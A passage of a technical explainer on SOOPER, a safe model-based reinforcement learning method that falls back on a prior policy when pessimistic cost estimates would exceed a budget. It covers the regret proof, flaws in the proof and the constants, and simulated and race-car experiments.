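(cost so far) + (pessimistic expected cost of this action, followed by the fallback policy).

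If the sum is below the budget d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback policy for the rest of the episode. To get the pessimistic cost, SOOPER simulates the fallback policy in the average model and adds λ_pessimism times the model's standard deviation at every step. This resembles CAP's penalty, but SOOPER evaluates only one policy this way and does not need to search for one that passes.

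Suppose the budget is 1, the robot has spent 0.4, and the model predicts a further 0.3. With an uncertainty penalty of 0.2, the total is 0.9 and the robot takes the action. With a penalty of 0.4, the total is 1.1 and it switches to the fallback policy. More data shrinks the penalty, so the robot may take the same action in a later episode.

### Imagined episodes without a constraint

The learner trains in the model, where it can try unsafe actions without harm. An imagined episode ends when the switching rule would call the fallback policy. The learner then receives a final reward equal to the lowest plausible reward that the fallback policy would earn from that point. SOOPER's final reward therefore depends on where the switch happens, unlike SAILR's fixed penalty of −1. If the final reward is 4, the learner gains by avoiding the switch only when it can earn more than 4 by continuing.

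The training problem now consists only of rewards, transitions and episode endings. It needs no cost limit or Lagrange multiplier, so MBPO can solve it with small changes to the code. Strictly, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process only if the state includes the remaining budget, as in Sauté RL.

SOOPER also adds (λ_explore + λ_expand) times the model's standard deviation to the reward at each step. The first weight provides the usual optimism about reward. The second rewards the agent for collecting data that will lower the pessimistic cost and so let more actions pass. The agent therefore explores while it works on its task and does not need a separate reward-free phase like ActSafe's.

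The regret proof compares the agent with the best safe policy in two stages. First, it bounds how much the best policy would lose if the agent ran it under the switching rule. Then it bounds how much the learner loses compared with the best solution of the training problem. Since that problem has no constraint, the standard argument from optimism applies. Both losses are at most a constant times the model uncertainty along the path that the agent actually takes, and that uncertainty shrinks with data. The regret over K episodes is of order

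Γ^(7/2) · √K,

where Γ is the most information that the measurements could provide about the dynamics. This is sublinear if Γ grows more slowly than K^(1/7), as it does for very smooth kernels.

The first stage has to address the objection that the agent may learn nothing about a blocked action, because it switches to the fallback policy instead of taking that action. The proof therefore assumes that the fallback policy adds Gaussian noise to its actions, which gives it some chance of trying actions close to the blocked one, so its data covers them too. The drawback is a constant that contains exp(D²/2s²), where D is the width of the action range and s is the standard deviation of the noise. With one action between −1 and 1, and a best policy whose probability density is at most 1, the constant is about 3,700 for s = 0.5 and about 10⁸⁶ for s = 0.1. To keep the constant small, a designer would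 need a fallback policy that acts very erratically and is still safe.

### Actual costs and a limit on the average

The switching rule adds up the actual cost of one episode, but the budget limits the average over episodes, so the safety proof is incomplete. Suppose a robot can squeeze through five gaps in a row. At each gap there is a 10% chance that a stack of chairs collapses and causes five bumps. The fallback policy goes round the gaps without a bump, and the budget is one bump per episode on average. Until the chairs fall, the robot has had no bumps, and one more gap followed by the fallback policy has an expected cost of 0.5, so the rule allows every gap. The chairs fall in 41% of episodes, so the expected cost is about 2, twice the budget, even though the model is exact.

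The proof bounds the cost of a switch by averaging over the lucky and unlucky outcomes of the previous action, but the robot switches only after an unlucky outcome and takes a new risk after a lucky one. With an exact model, any excess over the budget is at most what one unlucky step can add to the expected cost. The rule is therefore more reliable where harm builds up in small amounts than where a single accident can exceed the budget.

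Adding up advantages instead of actual costs would fix this problem. SAILR's proof uses the fact that a policy's expected cost equals the backup's expected cost plus the expected sum of the advantages of the actions the policy takes. Each gap has an advantage of 0.5, so a budget of 1 would allow two gaps, with an expected cost of 0.95.

The same mismatch can make the rule too strict. In the earlier room with two gaps, squeezing through a gap earns 1 and causes a bump half the time. With a budget of 1.1 bumps on average, the best policy squeezes through both gaps and earns 2. Under SOOPER's rule, a robot that bumps at the first gap goes around the second, because squeezing through it would raise the expected total to 1.5 bumps. The robot therefore earns 1.5 on average, however accurate its model is, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

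The regret theorem excludes this case only because it requires the best policy to pass the test with room to spare, whatever has happened in the episode so far. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* derives this from the assumptions that the best policy's expected cost is below the budget and that, from every state, the fallback policy costs no more than the best policy. Both assumptions hold in the room with two gaps, but the best policy there still fails the test after a bump. The theorem is for continuous problems with Gaussian noise, but the same situations can arise in those problems.

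### The theorem's constants and the code

The theorem gives formulas for all three weights. The table evaluates them for a discount factor of 0.99, four state dimensions, noise of 0.1, error bars of 6.5 standard deviations and a fallback policy with s = 0.5. It sets the other constants, such as the highest reward and cost per step, to 1.

| Weight on the model's standard deviation | Purpose | Value in the theorem |
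|---|---|---|
| λ_pessimism | Raises the predicted cost of the fallback policy | 19,000 |
| λ_explore | Rewards optimism about the task | 116,000 |
| λ_expand | Rewards data that lets more actions pass | More than 10²² |

If the fallback policy leaves one unit of the budget free, the standard deviations along its path must add up to less than about 0.00005 before the learner can take even one action. The last weight is so large mainly because its formula includes the cube of λ_pessimism. With this weight, the bonus exceeds an episode's total possible reward, which is at most 100, until the standard deviations add up to less than 10⁻²⁰.

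The code treats the weights as settings and replaces the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks, whose disagreement serves as the standard deviation. The theorem's guarantees therefore do not apply to it. On a cart-pole task, raising λ_pessimism kept the agent within its limit more consistently but reduced its reward. The exploration bonus worked best at a middle value, because the agent explored too little with a small bonus and lost reward by exploring too much with a large one.

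### Tests in simulation and on a race car

The main experiments used five simulated tasks, including walking, navigation and driving. The fallback policies came from simulators with altered physics, such as a different pole length, motor strength or friction. The driving simulator left out the forces between tyres and ground. SOOPER then learned in the correct environment. SAILR, CRPO and a Lagrange multiplier method started from the same policies. Each method had five runs per task, with costs averaged over 128 episodes at a time.

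SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that also met the limit. It still met the limit when random errors of up to 0.25 disturbed actions that range from −1 to 1, although the theorem assumes a different kind of noise. It also learned a cart-pole task from sets of three small greyscale images, using a pretrained vision network, and came close to the best reward without breaking the limit.

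The hardware test was a race-car task like the one for SBSRL. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its initial policy and kept the average cost within the limit. It also improved safely when the initial policy came from 25,000 recorded steps on the real car instead of a simulator.

In another test, imagined episodes no longer ended at a switch, so the learner got no signal that it was relying on the fallback policy and kept incurring high costs on the cart-pole and driving tasks. Combining the switching rule with CRPO kept the agent safe, but it learned more slowly and collected less reward.

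The choice of fallback policy also affected how fast the agent learned. In a navigation task, the designers halved the size of the goal and gave SOOPER a policy trained on the larger one. SOOPER learned faster than SAILR, which started from the same policy but used a simple braking manoeuvre as its backup. Two versions that trained their main policy from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes, although one of them could fall back on the policy trained for the larger goal.
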